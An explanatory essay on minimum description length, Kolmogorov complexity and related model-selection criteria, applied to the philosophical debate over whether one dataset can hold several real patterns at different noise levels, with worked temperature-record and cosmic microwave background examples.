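# Whether one dataset can have several valid compressed descriptions at different noise tolerances

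## Describing data as a pattern plus noise

Statisticians and philosophers of science often describe a dataset as a pattern plus noise. The pattern is a regularity that a short formula or program can generate and that comes close to the data. The noise is whatever someone must add to the pattern to get the data back exactly. Such a description counts as good when the two parts together are short. The minimum description length (MDL) principle, which the statistician Jorma Rissanen began to develop in 1978, turns this idea into a rule for choosing the model that gives the shortest total description of model and data. Philosophers disagree about whether such a rule works for data that contain more than one pattern.

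If a thermometer records the temperature at one spot every hour for ten years, the readings rise and fall once a day, because the Earth turns, and once a year, because it travels around the Sun. In *What do patterns in empirical data tell us*, the philosopher James McAllister (2009) lists further patterns in temperature records, including the passage of weather systems over days or weeks, El Niño events every 4 to 10 years, and the warming of the twentieth century.

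Suppose the average over the whole record is 10 °C, and one reading, from three in the afternoon in mid-July, is 27 °C. A daily curve that puts three o'clock at 5 degrees above the average gives 15 °C and leaves 12 degrees over. A yearly curve that puts mid-July at 9 degrees above the average gives 19 °C and leaves 8. Over ten years, the remainders from the daily curve follow the seasons, while those from the yearly curve follow day and night. Either curve could be taken as the pattern in the data. So could their sum, which gives 24 °C and leaves 3 degrees, but that remainder still contains the weather and slower cycles, which could also be counted as part of the pattern.

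McAllister (2026), in *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?*, writes the split as E(x) = A(x) + R_A(x), where E is the dataset, taken as a string of numbers, A is the pattern and R_A is the remainder, or noise. "Noise" here means the part of the data that the investigator is not interested in at the moment, and does not imply a measurement error. Some remainder makes the equation true for any string A of the right length, so preferring one split over another requires a further standard, which in MDL is length in bits.

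### Bits and code lengths

A bit is a binary digit, 0 or 1. A code is a rule that turns each possible dataset into its own string of bits, so that a receiver who knows the rule can recover the data. *Model Selection Based on Minimum Description Length* (Grünwald, 2000) gives an example from Rissanen with a three-letter alphabet, in which *a* becomes 0, *b* becomes 10 and *c* becomes 11. The message *aabac* becomes 0010011, which the receiver can read without separators because no codeword is the beginning of another.

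Short codewords are scarce. Once *a* has the single digit 0, every other codeword must begin with 1. This scarcity links code lengths to probabilities. For any probability distribution over a finite set of outcomes, there is a code in which an outcome of probability p takes −log₂ p bits, rounded up to a whole number. An outcome of probability 1/2 takes one bit, 1/4 takes two, and 1/1,024 takes ten. Rissanen's code therefore suits a source that produces *a* half of the time and *b* and *c* a quarter of the time each. A distribution can likewise be derived from a code. Someone who uses the code need not believe that the data came from such a source, and Grünwald treats the probabilities here purely as mathematical objects.

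Data are rarely compressible by luck, because there are 2ⁿ binary strings of length n and far fewer short descriptions. If a code is fixed in advance, the probability that it shortens a run of fair coin tosses by k bits is below 2⁻ᵏ. For a saving of 20 bits, that is less than one in a million. A large saving is therefore good evidence that the data have some regularity, but not that the code has captured the only one.

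### The two-part code

Grünwald (2004), in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, states the earliest form of MDL as a sum. Let D be the data and H a hypothesis about them. L(H) is the number of bits it takes to state the hypothesis, and L(D|H) is the number it takes to state the data to a receiver who already has the hypothesis. The best hypothesis is the one that minimises

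L(H) + L(D|H).

A description of this form is a two-part code. If H assigns probabilities to datasets, then L(D|H) is −log₂ P(D|H), by the rule above.

One of Grünwald's examples is a string of 10,000 binary digits with about four times as many 0s as 1s. The calculation below is for a string with exactly 8,000 0s and 2,000 1s in no discernible order.

- Copied out digit by digit, the string takes 10,000 bits.
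- Let H be the hypothesis that each digit is an independent toss of a coin that gives 1 with probability 0.2.
- Each 1 then costs −log₂ 0.2 = 2.3219 bits.
- Each 0 costs −log₂ 0.8 = 0.3219 bits.
- L(D|H) = 2,000 × 2.3219 + 8,000 × 0.3219 = 7,219 bits.
- To state H, the sender gives the number of 1s, which is one of 10,001 possibilities, so L(H) is 14 bits.
- The total is 7,233 bits, a saving of 2,767.
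- A rougher hypothesis sets the probability at 0.25, picked from a list of eight values (0, 1/8, 2/8 and so on), and takes only 3 bits to state.
- Each 1 now costs 2 bits and each 0 costs 0.4150, which makes L(D|H) 7,320 bits.
- The total is 7,323 bits, 90 more than before.

The rougher hypothesis takes 11 fewer bits to state, but the data then takes 101 more bits to describe. A hypothesis that contains the entire string leaves nothing else to describe, but it takes 10,000 bits to state and so saves nothing. The same method works for measurements like the hourly temperatures. The sender states the coefficients of a curve to some precision and then the deviation of each reading from the curve. A curve with as many coefficients as readings can pass through every reading, but the coefficients then take up the space that the deviations used to.

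The probabilities that H assigns determine L(D|H), but L(H) depends on the choice of code for hypotheses, and a hypothesis that is short in one code may be long in another. Grünwald calls the two-part version of MDL "crude" for this reason, and later "refined" versions do without a separate code for hypotheses.

### Kolmogorov complexity

Hypotheses about biased coins capture only one sort of regularity, the proportion of 1s. Another of Grünwald's strings consists of the block 0001 repeated 2,500 times. The best-fitting coin gives 1 with probability 1/4, and under that hypothesis the string takes 2,500 × 2 + 7,500 × 0.4150, or about 8,113 bits, to encode. Yet a program of some forty characters prints the string exactly, and at eight bits a character it takes less than 400 bits. The string looks very noisy under the coin hypothesis but has no noise under the program. This is consistent with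 MDL, because Grünwald defines noise relative to a model, as the number of bits still needed once the model is given. Calling data noisy therefore means only that the current model does not compress them, and a different model might.

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints the string and then halts. For a run of fair coin tosses, it is almost always about the length of the run, because the shortest program is then a print command containing the whole string. The digits of π look just as disorderly, but a fixed program can compute them given the number of digits to print, so only the description of that number grows.

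The definition depends on the programming language, but only within limits. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin independently proved that, for any two general-purpose languages, the shortest programs for the same string differ in length by at most a constant that depends only on the languages. This constant hardly matters for a long string, but for a few dozen measurements it may be larger than every difference of interest, in which case the theorem is little help.

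Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable, meaning that no program can take an arbitrary string and return the length of its shortest program. Finding a short program gives an upper bound, but no general method can show that nothing shorter exists. Practical MDL therefore uses restricted codes, such as those based on coin-flip models or polynomials, whose shortest descriptions can be calculated. As a result, it will always miss some regularities.

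Vitányi and Li (2008), in *Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity*, study the unrestricted version, which they call ideal MDL. It replaces both terms of the sum with Kolmogorov complexities and minimises K(H) + K(D|H). Here K(D|H) is the length of the shortest program that produces the data when given the hypothesis as input. They concede that even in this version, one can usually divide the same data into meaningful and random information in many ways. In a painting, for example, the relevant information may be the scene, the brush strokes or some finer detail, depending on the viewer's interest. They then look for a mathematical condition that would force a sensible division.

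### What "noise level" can mean

Writers in this debate use "noise level" for several different quantities, and a claim that is true of one can be false of another.

McAllister usually means the size of the leftover, which is how far the data lie from the pattern, in degrees or as a share of the total variation. By this measure, the yearly curve fits the July reading better than the daily curve does, leaving 8 degrees over instead of 12.

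In MDL the noise level is instead the number of bits needed to state the leftover. A larger leftover often takes more bits. Grünwald's earlier paper describes a code for polynomials in which the length of the data, given the curve, equals the total squared error plus a constant, so a larger error always takes more bits. But a large leftover can take few bits if the code can exploit regularities in it. Ten years of hourly readings make about 87,600 numbers. If the leftover alternates between +5 and −5 degrees, it is large, but a one-line program can generate all of it. If a fair coin decides each hour whether the leftover is +0.1 or −0.1 degrees, it is fifty times smaller but takes one bit per reading, or about 87,600 bits in all.

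"Noise level" can also refer to an allowance set before choosing a pattern, called the noise tolerance here. An investigator might decide to accept only patterns that leave no more than 10% of the data unexplained. This figure depends on the investigator's purposes, not on the data. McAllister thinks such a threshold may be adequate as a practical guide to handling data, but that a mere convention cannot show which patterns correspond to something in the world. Still, the philosopher Steve Petersen reports in *Multiple Patterns, Multiple Explanations* (2023) that McAllister wants any compression-based method of model choice to at least be able to take a preset tolerance into account, since scientists plausibly do so when they study different patterns in the same data.

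### Lossless and lossy description

A two-part code is lossless, meaning the receiver can rebuild the data exactly from the two parts. A lossy description drops some of the detail. In *Real Patterns* (1991), the philosopher Daniel Dennett illustrates the difference with six printed frames of 900 dots each. All six come from one program that prints five black bars, a pattern he calls "bar code", and then adds a different amount of random noise to each frame. Sending a frame dot by dot takes 900 bits. A sender who wants an exact copy can instead send "bar code" with a list of exceptions, which is also lossless. A lossy description is enough for a sender who doesn't need an exact copy. One who cares how much noise there is, but not where it falls, can send "bar code with 25% noise", and one who doesn't care about the noise can send just "bar code".

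Singling out one dot among 900 takes about 10 bits, so a frame with nine wrong dots needs some 90 bits of exceptions on top of the few that describe the bars. With a quarter of the dots wrong, the list would take 2,250 bits, far more than the plain copy. The coin code instead marks each dot as right or wrong, using 2 bits for a wrong one and 0.4150 for a right one, which comes to 225 × 2 + 675 × 0.4150, or about 730 bits. The bars still compress the frame, but not by much. The description "bar code with 25% noise" might take a few dozen bits, but it fits an enormous number of different frames equally well.

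Lossless descriptions of the same data can be ranked by total length, which includes the bits needed to correct the pattern's errors. A rougher pattern needs more bits for corrections. If the sender leaves the corrections out, length alone is no longer enough to rank the descriptions, because the one that says least would always win. For example, "about 10 °C" is shorter than any curve through the temperature record. Someone must therefore decide how much error is acceptable, and different choices may favour different patterns. Information theorists plot the fewest bits that suffice at each amount of error as a rate-distortion curve, and Kolmogorov's structure function plays a similar role for a single string.

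Much of the dispute over multiple patterns arises because writers mean different kinds of description. McAllister (2007), in *Model Selection and the Multiplicity of Patterns in Empirical Data*, objected that MDL and related techniques look for a single model closest to the truth, although many datasets show several patterns. He counts any additive component of the data as a pattern, however long its remainder is. Petersen counts a program as a pattern in the data only if the program and its noise term together are shorter than the data.

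The literature contains four answers to the question about the temperature record. Read strictly, the MDL rule implies that the description with the shortest total length is the single best one. McAllister argues that every pattern has an equal claim to correspond to something in the world, whatever noise comes with it. Dennett holds that more than one pattern can be real in the same data, and that which one a person should use depends on how much noise they can tolerate. Petersen regards the daily cycle, the yearly cycle and the other patterns as parts of one best description, which nobody yet has in full.

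## The view that one description is best

MDL treats the noise level as part of the hypothesis, so the search for the shortest total description sets it along with the pattern. The investigator doesn't have to decide in advance how far a pattern may lie from the data. The case for a single best description rests largely on this point, because the choice of description then seems not to depend on the investigator's purposes.

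For measurements, Grünwald turns a curve into a hypothesis that assigns probabilities by adding Gaussian noise, meaning that the deviations from the curve follow a bell-shaped distribution centred on zero. The width of the bell depends on the variance σ², the average squared deviation. Given the curve and the variance, a record of n readings takes

L(D|H) = (n/2) log₂(2πσ²) + S / (2σ² ln 2)

bits, where S is the sum of the squared deviations of the readings from the curve. (A further term for the precision of the readings is the same for every hypothesis, so it drops out of any comparison.) Raising σ² lengthens the left-hand term and shortens the right-hand one. Their sum is smallest when σ² equals S/n, the average squared deviation that the curve actually leaves.

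A message gets longer if the sender understates or overstates the noise. Suppose that 87,600 temperatures typically lie 2 degrees from a curve, so that S/n is 4. A sender who gives the typical deviation as 1 degree needs about 102,000 more bits than one who gives it correctly, and a sender who gives it as 4 degrees needs about 40,200 more.

With the best value of σ², the length is (n/2) log₂(S/n) plus a constant. A pattern that reduces the leftover variance from a to b therefore saves (n/2) log₂(a/b) bits, so halving the leftover variance saves half a bit per reading.

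### What a parameter costs

If parameters cost nothing to state, adding another one would almost always shorten the message. The statisticians Hansen and Yu, in *Model Selection and the Principle of Minimum Description Length*, explain where the cost comes from. An estimate based on n readings is typically off by an amount proportional to 1/√n, so it is pointless to state it any more finely than that. Cutting the range of a parameter into steps of this size gives about √n possible values, and it takes log₂√n, or (1/2) log₂ n, bits to name one of them. A hypothesis with k parameters then has a total length of about

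(n/2) log₂(S/n) + (k/2) log₂ n.

The string of 10,000 coin tosses described earlier shows why this precision is about right. The sender used 14 bits for the exact number of 1s, which fixes the probability to within 1/10,000. Steps of 1/100 would have taken only 6.6 bits and lengthened the rest of the message by about one bit at most. The list of eight probabilities was so coarse that it made the whole message longer.

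As Hansen and Yu report, Rissanen proved in 1986 that for a well-behaved family with k parameters, any code designed without knowing their values needs, on average, at least about (k/2) log₂ n extra bits to describe n data points. The penalty on extra parameters therefore follows from a limit on compression, not just from a preference for simple curves.

Grünwald adds that if one of the candidate hypotheses generated the data, and the code for hypotheses does not change with the sample size, then for a wide range of models the two-part rule will select that hypothesis once the sample is large enough. Rissanen did not think that a true hypothesis has to exist, and MDL's defenders treat this result as a sanity check. It still matters for the noise level, because the selected hypothesis includes the variance.

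### Ten years of hourly temperatures

The temperature record can now be worked through in full, using an artificial one whose ingredients are known. It has 87,600 hourly readings, and each is the sum of an overall average and four other things:

- a yearly wave that swings 10 degrees either side of the average, with a variance of 50;
- a daily wave that swings 4 degrees either side, with a variance of 8;
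- a steady warming of 0.245 °C over the decade, with a variance of 0.005;
- independent Gaussian noise with a variance of 4.

Over ten whole years these are almost uncorrelated, so their variances add up to 62.005. A wave of known period has two parameters, its size and its timing, and the warming has one. Each parameter takes (1/2) log₂ 87,600, or 8.2 bits. Every hypothesis also includes the average and the noise variance, so the bits for those cancel. Listing which of the three patterns are present always takes three bits, one for each pattern. The table gives the bits saved compared with a hypothesis that has only an average and noise. It assumes that the leftover variances exactly match what the ingredients imply, but in a real sample they would differ slightly.

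| Patterns in the hypothesis | Leftover variance | Bits saved on the data | Bits for extra parameters | Net saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.005 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Warming | 62.000 | 5.1 | 8.2 | −3.1 |
| Daily | 54.005 | 8,729 | 16.4 | 8,713 |
| Daily and warming | 54.000 | 8,735 | 24.6 | 8,710 |
| Yearly | 12.005 | 103,751 | 16.4 | 103,735 |
| Yearly and warming | 12.000 | 103,778 | 24.6 | 103,753 |
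| Yearly and daily | 4.005 | 173,120 | 32.8 | 173,087 |
| All three | 4.000 | 173,199 | 41.0 | 173,158 |

Each cycle compresses the record on its own, but the sum of all three patterns compresses it most. The best description therefore includes both cycles, although McAllister's objection might suggest that it would keep only one. Its noise variance is 4, which matches the noise added to the record, even though the method was not given this figure.

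The number of bits a pattern saves depends on what else the hypothesis contains. The daily cycle saves 8,729 bits by itself but 69,369, about eight times as many, once the hypothesis includes the yearly cycle. It removes 8 units of variance in both cases, but the saving depends on the proportion of the unexplained variance it removes. That proportion is about an eighth when 62 units are unexplained and two thirds when 12 are.

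The same effect is stronger for the warming, which takes 8 bits to describe. Alone, it saves only 5 bits, so MDL leaves it out. It saves 6 bits when the description already includes the daily cycle, which is still too few, but 26 when it includes the yearly cycle and 79 when it includes both. Someone who tested each pattern separately against the raw record would accept the two cycles and conclude that there was no warming.

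Fixing the noise level in advance would also change this result. For a given σ², including the warming saves 316/σ² bits, whatever else the hypothesis contains. If an investigator set σ² above about 38, the saving would be below 8.2 bits, and the warming would be left out even if the hypothesis included both cycles.

Almost all of the winning description is noise. If the thermometer records tenths of a degree, encoding the readings takes about 731,100 bits under the hypothesis with no patterns and about 557,900 under the one with all three. Stating all seven parameters, including the average and the variance, takes fewer than 60 bits.

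Real weather would give smaller savings because it is autocorrelated, so a warm hour usually follows another warm hour. A code that predicts each reading from the one before captures much of the slow rise and fall, leaving less for the cycles to save. If the noise in the artificial record had a correlation of 0.95 from one hour to the next, the two cycles together would save about 55,700 bits compared with such a code, instead of 173,120. The 87,600 readings would be only as useful for detecting a slow trend as about 2,250 independent ones. The warming would then save about 2 bits even with both cycles in place, and MDL would drop it.

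### The Akaike criterion

The best-known alternative to the (k/2) log₂ n penalty is the information criterion (AIC) that the statistician Hirotugu Akaike published in 1973. Dowe, Gardner and Oppy, in *Bayes not Bust! Why Simplicity is no Problem for Bayesians*, give it as −2 log L + 2k, where L is the probability that the best-fitting member of a family assigns to the data and k is the number of parameters. A lower score is better. When the formula is halved and converted into bits, each parameter adds 1.44 bits, however many readings there are.

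With a penalty of 1.44 bits, AIC includes the warming even without the cycles, because the warming saves 5.1 bits. This is correct here, since the record does contain a warming. But a penalty this low also lets in trends that are not there. In a long record of pure noise, a straight-line trend would save more than 1.44 bits by chance about one time in six, and more than 8.2 bits about once in 1,350 times.

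The two criteria also serve different purposes. AIC is meant to select the family that will best predict new data from the same source. Myung, Navarro and Pitt (2006) point out in *Model Selection by Normalized Maximum Likelihood* that AIC's derivation assumes the data have a true distribution, an assumption rejected in MDL.

The better criterion depends on how the data are generated, because a large penalty on parameters excludes spurious effects but also weak real ones. Hansen and Yu write that AIC gives the best predictions if the source has infinitely many parameters, but tends to choose too large a model if the true model is finite and among the candidates. They tested this on simulated sets of 20 observations with eight candidate variables. When only one variable mattered, AIC found the right model in 20% of the sets, the (k/2) log n rule in 40%, and one of the more refined MDL codes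 in 70%. When all eight variables had weak effects, AIC's median error was 10.2, compared with 11.0 for the (k/2) log n rule.

### Codes that leave the parameters unstated

The two-part version of MDL is crude because the choice of a code for hypotheses is arbitrary. This hardly mattered for the temperature record, where most of the gaps were large. The two-part code is also wasteful because it has several codewords for the same string. For example, a sender could transmit the same string of coin tosses with a stated probability of 0.20 or 0.21.

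Refined MDL uses a single code for a whole family of hypotheses, such as all possible coins. No code can reach the ideal of always doing as well as the best coin chosen in hindsight. That ideal would use no bits for ten tosses that all come up 0, because a coin that never gives 1 makes that string certain, and 10 bits for five 0s and five 1s. Adding up the probabilities that the best coin in hindsight gives to every possible string of ten tosses, as Myung and colleagues do, gives about 4.66, but the probabilities behind a real code cannot add up to more than 1.

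Normalised maximum likelihood (NML) deals with this by dividing each probability by their total, 4.66. Every string then takes log₂ 4.66, or about 2.2, bits more than it would with the best coin in hindsight. This excess is called the regret, and no other code has a smaller worst-case regret. The logarithm of the total also measures the complexity of the family, because the total is large when the family can fit many datasets well.

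A Bayesian mixture code gives each string its average probability over all the coins, weighted by a prior. With equal weights, ten 0s have a probability of 1/11 and take 3.5 bits, while a particular string of five 0s and five 1s has a probability of 1/2,772 and takes 11.4 bits. The regret is therefore 3.5 bits for the first string and 1.4 bits for the second. A two-part code that first states the number of 1s, one of 11 possibilities, has a regret of 3.5 bits for both. Grünwald shows that the mixture is never longer than a two-part code with the same weights, because it adds up the weighted probabilities from all the coins, while the two-part code uses only the best one.

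A prequential code (the word combines "predictive" and "sequential") encodes each toss with a probability estimated from the tosses before it. The receiver has already decoded those tosses and can work out the same estimate, so the sender doesn't need to send any parameters. Instead, the early tosses take extra bits because the first estimates are poor. If the estimated probability of a 1 after t tosses with k 1s is (k + 1)/(t + 2), then ten 0s in a row have a probability of 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 and so on up to 10/11, which comes to 1/11, the same as in the mixture. Hansen and Yu show that for coins the two codes always assign the same probability.

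Hansen and Yu compare two-part, mixture and prequential codes on the Dow-Jones share index, recording for each of 6,429 trading days whether the return was higher than the previous day's. It was higher on 3,181 days. Copying the string takes 6,429 bits, the two-part code takes 6,441, and the mixture and prequential codes each take 6,434. All three codes are longer than copying, so for this family of hypotheses the whole string is noise. Hansen and Yu then let the probability for each day depend on the day before, and a prequential code took only 6,181 bits. The fitted noise level is therefore the best one only for the hypotheses considered.

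NML also accounts for differences that a parameter count misses. In psychology, Stevens' law and Fechner's law both relate the physical intensity of a stimulus to how strong it feels. Stevens' law is a power curve and Fechner's is logarithmic, and each has two free parameters. Grünwald describes an experiment in which Myung, Balasubramanian and Pitt generated samples of four points from Fechner's law and fitted both laws to each sample. Stevens' law fitted better in 67% of the samples, even though they all came from Fechner's law. Stevens' law can fit more kinds of data, so its NML penalty is larger, whereas the (k/2) log₂ n penalty is the same for both laws.

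The refined codes still require some choices. For Gaussian noise around an unknown average, the total that NML divides by is infinite, because the average could lie anywhere. In 1996 Rissanen published a repair that states a bound on the average first, which makes the description slightly longer. Grünwald concedes that any such repair slightly favours some values over others. For a family with a fixed number of parameters and a large sample, the refined codes and a well-designed two-part code all add about (k/2) log₂ n bits and differ by an amount that stops growing with n. In the temperature table, that difference could affect the comparison between the warming and no pattern at all, which are 3 bits apart, but not the comparisons with gaps of thousands of bits.

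### Minimum message length

In 1968, ten years before Rissanen, the computer scientist Chris Wallace and his coauthor David Boulton published a similar rule, the minimum message length (MML) principle. Dowe and colleagues defend it as a general theory of scientific inference. MML always uses a two-part code, with definite parameter values in the first part. It keeps the total length small on average, weighting hypotheses by their prior probabilities, while Rissanen's later codes keep the regret small in the worst case.

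Sender and receiver draw up the codebook before they see any data. Dowe and colleagues give the example of 100 trials with an unknown chance of success, where every chance from 0 to 1 is equally likely beforehand. The best codebook contains only ten estimates, and any result from 33 to 49 successes leads to the estimate 0.41. The estimates are coarse, but 100 trials could not support much finer ones. If the true chance is 0.41, exactly 41 successes has a probability of 0.081, while 33 and 49 each have a probability of about 0.022, so neither would be a surprising result. Ten is the square root of 100, which agrees with the rule that n readings support about √n distinct values.

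Perhaps the most direct argument for a single correct division between pattern and noise comes from MML. If the first part of the message leaves out some of the pattern, the second part still contains a regularity, so it could be encoded more briefly. If the first part contains some noise, the message includes that information twice, because the first part was calculated from the data and the receiver could recover the same information from the second part. Neither message can be the shortest. Dowe and colleagues conclude that the first part of the shortest message contains all the information relevant to the true model, and nothing else.

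The argument rules out the yearly curve as a complete account of the temperature record, since the residual still contains the daily cycle. But it works only if the codebook has a hypothesis that can express that cycle. If the codebook contained only yearly curves, the daily cycle would stay in the second part of the message, and no permitted message would be shorter. Dowe and colleagues allow for this when they define the pattern as the information relevant to the quantities being estimated. The argument gives one best division for a given set of hypotheses and prior probabilities.

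The two schools also disagree about what the best description is. For Dowe and colleagues, it is the most probable theory. Rissanen thought it a mistake to assume that any distribution generated the data, and he regarded a hypothesis as a summary of some regularities in the data. There is still a practical reason to want a single description. A full Bayesian analysis of how a group of species evolved yields a mixture of many family trees, which Grünwald says is almost impossible to interpret, and a biologist who wants insight from the data needs one tree.

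### Near-ties

The shortest description may be only slightly shorter than its rivals, and MML interprets the gap as a ratio of probabilities. Dowe and colleagues point out that the length of a message is minus the logarithm of the joint probability of the hypothesis and the data, so a message of L bits corresponds to a probability of 2⁻ᴸ. If two hypotheses describe the same data in messages that differ by d bits, the one with the shorter message is 2ᵈ times as probable. A gap of one bit means odds of 2 to 1, and a gap of ten bits means 1,024 to 1. Someone who follows Rissanen can instead read 2ᵈ as the factor by which one code gives the data a higher probability than the other, without treating it as the odds that a hypothesis is true.

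Some near-ties are harmless to this view. In the temperature record, stating the daily swing as 4.01 degrees instead of 4.00 lengthens the message by about 0.8 bits, so the odds favoring 4.00 are less than 2 to 1. The best description is a small cluster of curves too similar to count as different patterns.

A near-tie matters more when it is between a pattern and no pattern. Without the cycles, the description with a warming trend is 3.1 bits longer than the one with no pattern, which gives odds of about 9 to 1 against the warming. That result depends on how the sender encodes the warming. Hansen and Yu show that a mixture code with a Gaussian prior needs (1/2) log₂(1 + nτ) bits for a parameter, where τ is the ratio of the prior's variance to the noise variance. The standard figure of 8.2 bits corresponds to a τ of about 1. When the noise includes both cycles, this treats a trend of 27 °C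 per decade as nothing unusual. A sender who expects trends of around 1 °C per decade needs only 3.4 bits. The description with warming is then 1.6 bits shorter, which gives odds of 3 to 1 in favour of the warming.

When the hypothesis already includes both cycles, adding the warming shortens the message by 71 bits, which gives odds of about 2 × 10²¹ to 1 in favor of including it. Using a few more or fewer bits to encode a parameter doesn't change that conclusion.

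When the gaps between hypotheses are small, Hansen and Yu advise looking at several that fit well, not just the best one. They quote the statistician Colin Mallows, who thought the main value of such rankings was to help statisticians recognise ambiguities in their data. A hypothesis that loses by a wide margin can also capture some of the structure in the data. The yearly curve needs 69,423 more bits than the sum of all three patterns, which rules it out as a complete description of the record, but it still shortens the record by more than 100,000 bits.

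## The view that every pattern has an equal claim

McAllister would not count the yearly curve's extra 69,423 bits against it. He holds that neither length in bits nor any other feature of the data indicates which patterns correspond to something in the world. He has defended this view since 1997 but has changed his mind about what it implies.

### Patterns that investigators choose

McAllister (1997), in *Phenomena and Patterns in Data Sets*, was replying to the philosophers James Bogen and James Woodward, who argued in 1988 that scientific theories explain phenomena, not individual data points. Repeated measurements of the melting point of lead, for example, differ slightly, and no theory tries to account for each reading. The phenomenon is the constant melting point, which appears as a horizontal line on a graph of the readings. Bogen and Woodward thought the world contains relatively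 few phenomena and that scientists discover them in their data.

McAllister's argument against them runs as follows.

1. Any dataset equals any pattern of the same length plus a remainder. The readings for lead are a horizontal line plus one remainder, and they are also a wavy line plus another.
2. If only some of these patterns correspond to phenomena, those patterns must have a property that the rest lack. Woodward had suggested stability, simplicity and recurrence.
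3. Infinitely many patterns have any such property, because adding a constant to a pattern gives another one with the same property. The data contain all of them, each with its own remainder.
4. To shorten the list, someone must also set a limit on the noise.
5. A limit of zero leaves only the pattern that copies every data point, which is what Bogen and Woodward said theories do not explain.
6. Nothing in the data favours one limit above zero over another, so investigators have to stipulate it.

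McAllister concluded that investigators decide which patterns count as phenomena. Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses, and Newton described them as slightly different curves that allow for the pull of other bodies and leave less noise. On McAllister's account, Kepler and Newton were explaining different phenomena, and neither had picked the wrong one.

Minimum description length (MDL) recovered the noise level of the artificial temperature record without being given one, which is a reason to think the data provide grounds for choosing one noise level over another. McAllister could answer that preferring short descriptions is also a stipulation. But it differs from stipulating a noise level because it applies to every dataset without anyone having to say how much noise is acceptable.

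### From chosen patterns to real ones

In 1997 McAllister also considered the idea that every pattern corresponds to a phenomenon, but he rejected it because it would imply infinitely many phenomena. In a later article on what patterns tell us about the world, published online in 2009 and in print in 2011, he accepts a version of it. He argues that the world produces the whole of every reading, so some factor in the world must produce each additive part. Every pattern is therefore evidence of some structure, however much noise comes with it. He adds that distinct patterns are evidence of distinct structures, and concludes that the world contains all possible structures. He calls such a world "radically polymorphous".

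McAllister denies that this is relativism, since all the structures exist for every observer. Only the label "phenomenon" still depends on the investigator, who gives it to whichever structure a project is about. He still holds that all patterns are evidence of structures, but he now calls it a hunch that there are as many structures as patterns.

Even if a whole record has causes, its components may not each have one. A reading of 27 °C equals 500 minus 473, but nothing warmed the thermometer by 500 degrees or cooled it by 473. The season, the time of day and the weather determine the reading, and anyone can split it afterwards on paper. This counts against McAllister's argument that the total would be undetermined if a component had no cause. Components with their own causes respond separately when conditions change. If the Earth's axis were not tilted, most of the yearly wave would disappear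 and the daily wave would remain. No comparable change would remove an arbitrary string of numbers and leave the rest of the record in place.

McAllister may mean something weaker, because he says only that some subset of the causal factors lies behind each pattern, and that the subset may be unknown. If any mixture of fragments of causes counts as a structure, his conclusion is hard to deny. But it would then be equally true of every string of numbers, and a scientist would learn nothing from finding a particular pattern.

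### The microwave background

McAllister's main example is a faint microwave signal that comes from the whole sky. Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson treated it as noise when they set out to study how satellites reflect radio waves. McAllister lists five patterns that cosmologists have since found in measurements of this radiation.

| Pattern | Form | Amplitude | What cosmologists take it as evidence of |
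|---|---|---|---|
| Isotropic background | The same in every direction | 2.7 K | The separation of matter and radiation in the early universe |
| Dipole | One warm pole and one cool pole | 3.4 × 10⁻³ K | The Earth's motion relative to the matter that last scattered the radiation |
| Quadrupole | Two warm poles and two cool poles | 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ K | Radio emission from the Milky Way |
| Ripples | Irregular, on scales of 10° and above | 3.1 × 10⁻⁵ K | Uneven matter in the early universe, from which galaxies formed |
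| Acoustic oscillations | Irregular, on a scale of about 1° | 6.9 × 10⁻⁵ K | The flatness of the universe |

Woodward had suggested that a pattern corresponds to a phenomenon only if its remainder is randomly distributed. The acoustic oscillations fail this test, because subtracting them leaves the dipole and everything else in the table, but cosmologists still accept them. McAllister concludes that a large or patterned remainder does not disqualify a pattern.

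He is wrong to say that the isotropic background comes with much more noise than any of the other patterns. He defines noise as the discrepancy between pattern and data. Subtracting the isotropic background leaves a few thousandths of a kelvin, while subtracting the acoustic oscillations leaves almost the full 2.7 K. The claim also fails if noise is measured as a share of the variance. A constant explains none of the variance, but the three faintest patterns together explain less than 0.2% of it, so they leave nearly as much unexplained. Correcting the error strengthens his case against noise thresholds, since the acoustic oscillations are real even though what remains after subtracting them is about 39,000 times their size.

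In *Model Selection and the Multiplicity of Patterns in Empirical Data*, McAllister uses this kind of example to criticize statistical methods. He argues that if a dataset contains evidence of several phenomena, several models must count as close to the truth. MDL, the Akaike criterion and methods based on algorithmic information theory each return only one, so he judges them all inadequate.

The single model that MDL selected for the temperature record contained three patterns, so the charge's assumption that one model means one pattern is false. A model of the microwave sky can likewise include the isotropic background, the dipole and the fainter patterns, and Petersen bases his reply to McAllister on this possibility. The ripples and acoustic oscillations are irregular, so a point-by-point map of them would take many bits. An MDL hypothesis can instead give the typical size of the fluctuations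 at each angular scale, which takes far fewer bits.

### How few patterns shorten the data

An additive split is always available, but one that shortens the description is very rare. Suppose copying a dataset takes 1,000 bits. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strings that could serve as the pattern. To save 50 bits, a pattern and its remainder must together take no more than 950 bits, so the pattern alone must take no more than 950.

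The Arbital entry *Most complex things are not very compressible* points out that a language has at most 2¹⁰¹ programs of 100 bits or fewer. By the same count, it has fewer than 2⁹⁵¹ programs of 950 bits or fewer, so fewer than one 1,000-bit pattern in 2⁴⁹, or about 560 trillion, can be stated briefly enough to save 50 bits. Most of those patterns still wouldn't shorten the description, because they don't resemble the data. A typical pattern takes about 1,000 bits to state and leaves a remainder that takes another 1,000. This count holds in every programming language, although which programs are short varies between languages.

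Suppose an arbitrary pattern is added to the hypothesis for the temperature record, which already contains both cycles and the warming. A fair coin decides, for each of the 87,600 hours, whether the pattern is +1 or −1 degree. Stating the coin tosses takes 87,600 bits. Subtracting the pattern from the record raises the leftover variance from 4 to 5, which adds another 14,100 bits, so the message becomes about 101,700 bits longer.

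Choosing the signs after looking at the data doesn't help. Suppose the pattern always has the same sign as the leftover, with the best fixed size, about 1.6 degrees. The leftover variance falls to 1.45, which saves about 64,000 bits under the Gaussian code, but the signs still take 87,600 bits to state. Even a code designed for the new leftover could only break even, because the sign of each original leftover carries exactly one bit.

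McAllister can accept all of this and still say that a pattern that lengthens the description has a cause. But if compression is a sensible test, the count shows that the data single out a tiny minority of patterns, which contradicts his separate claim that they single out none.

### Changing the other causes

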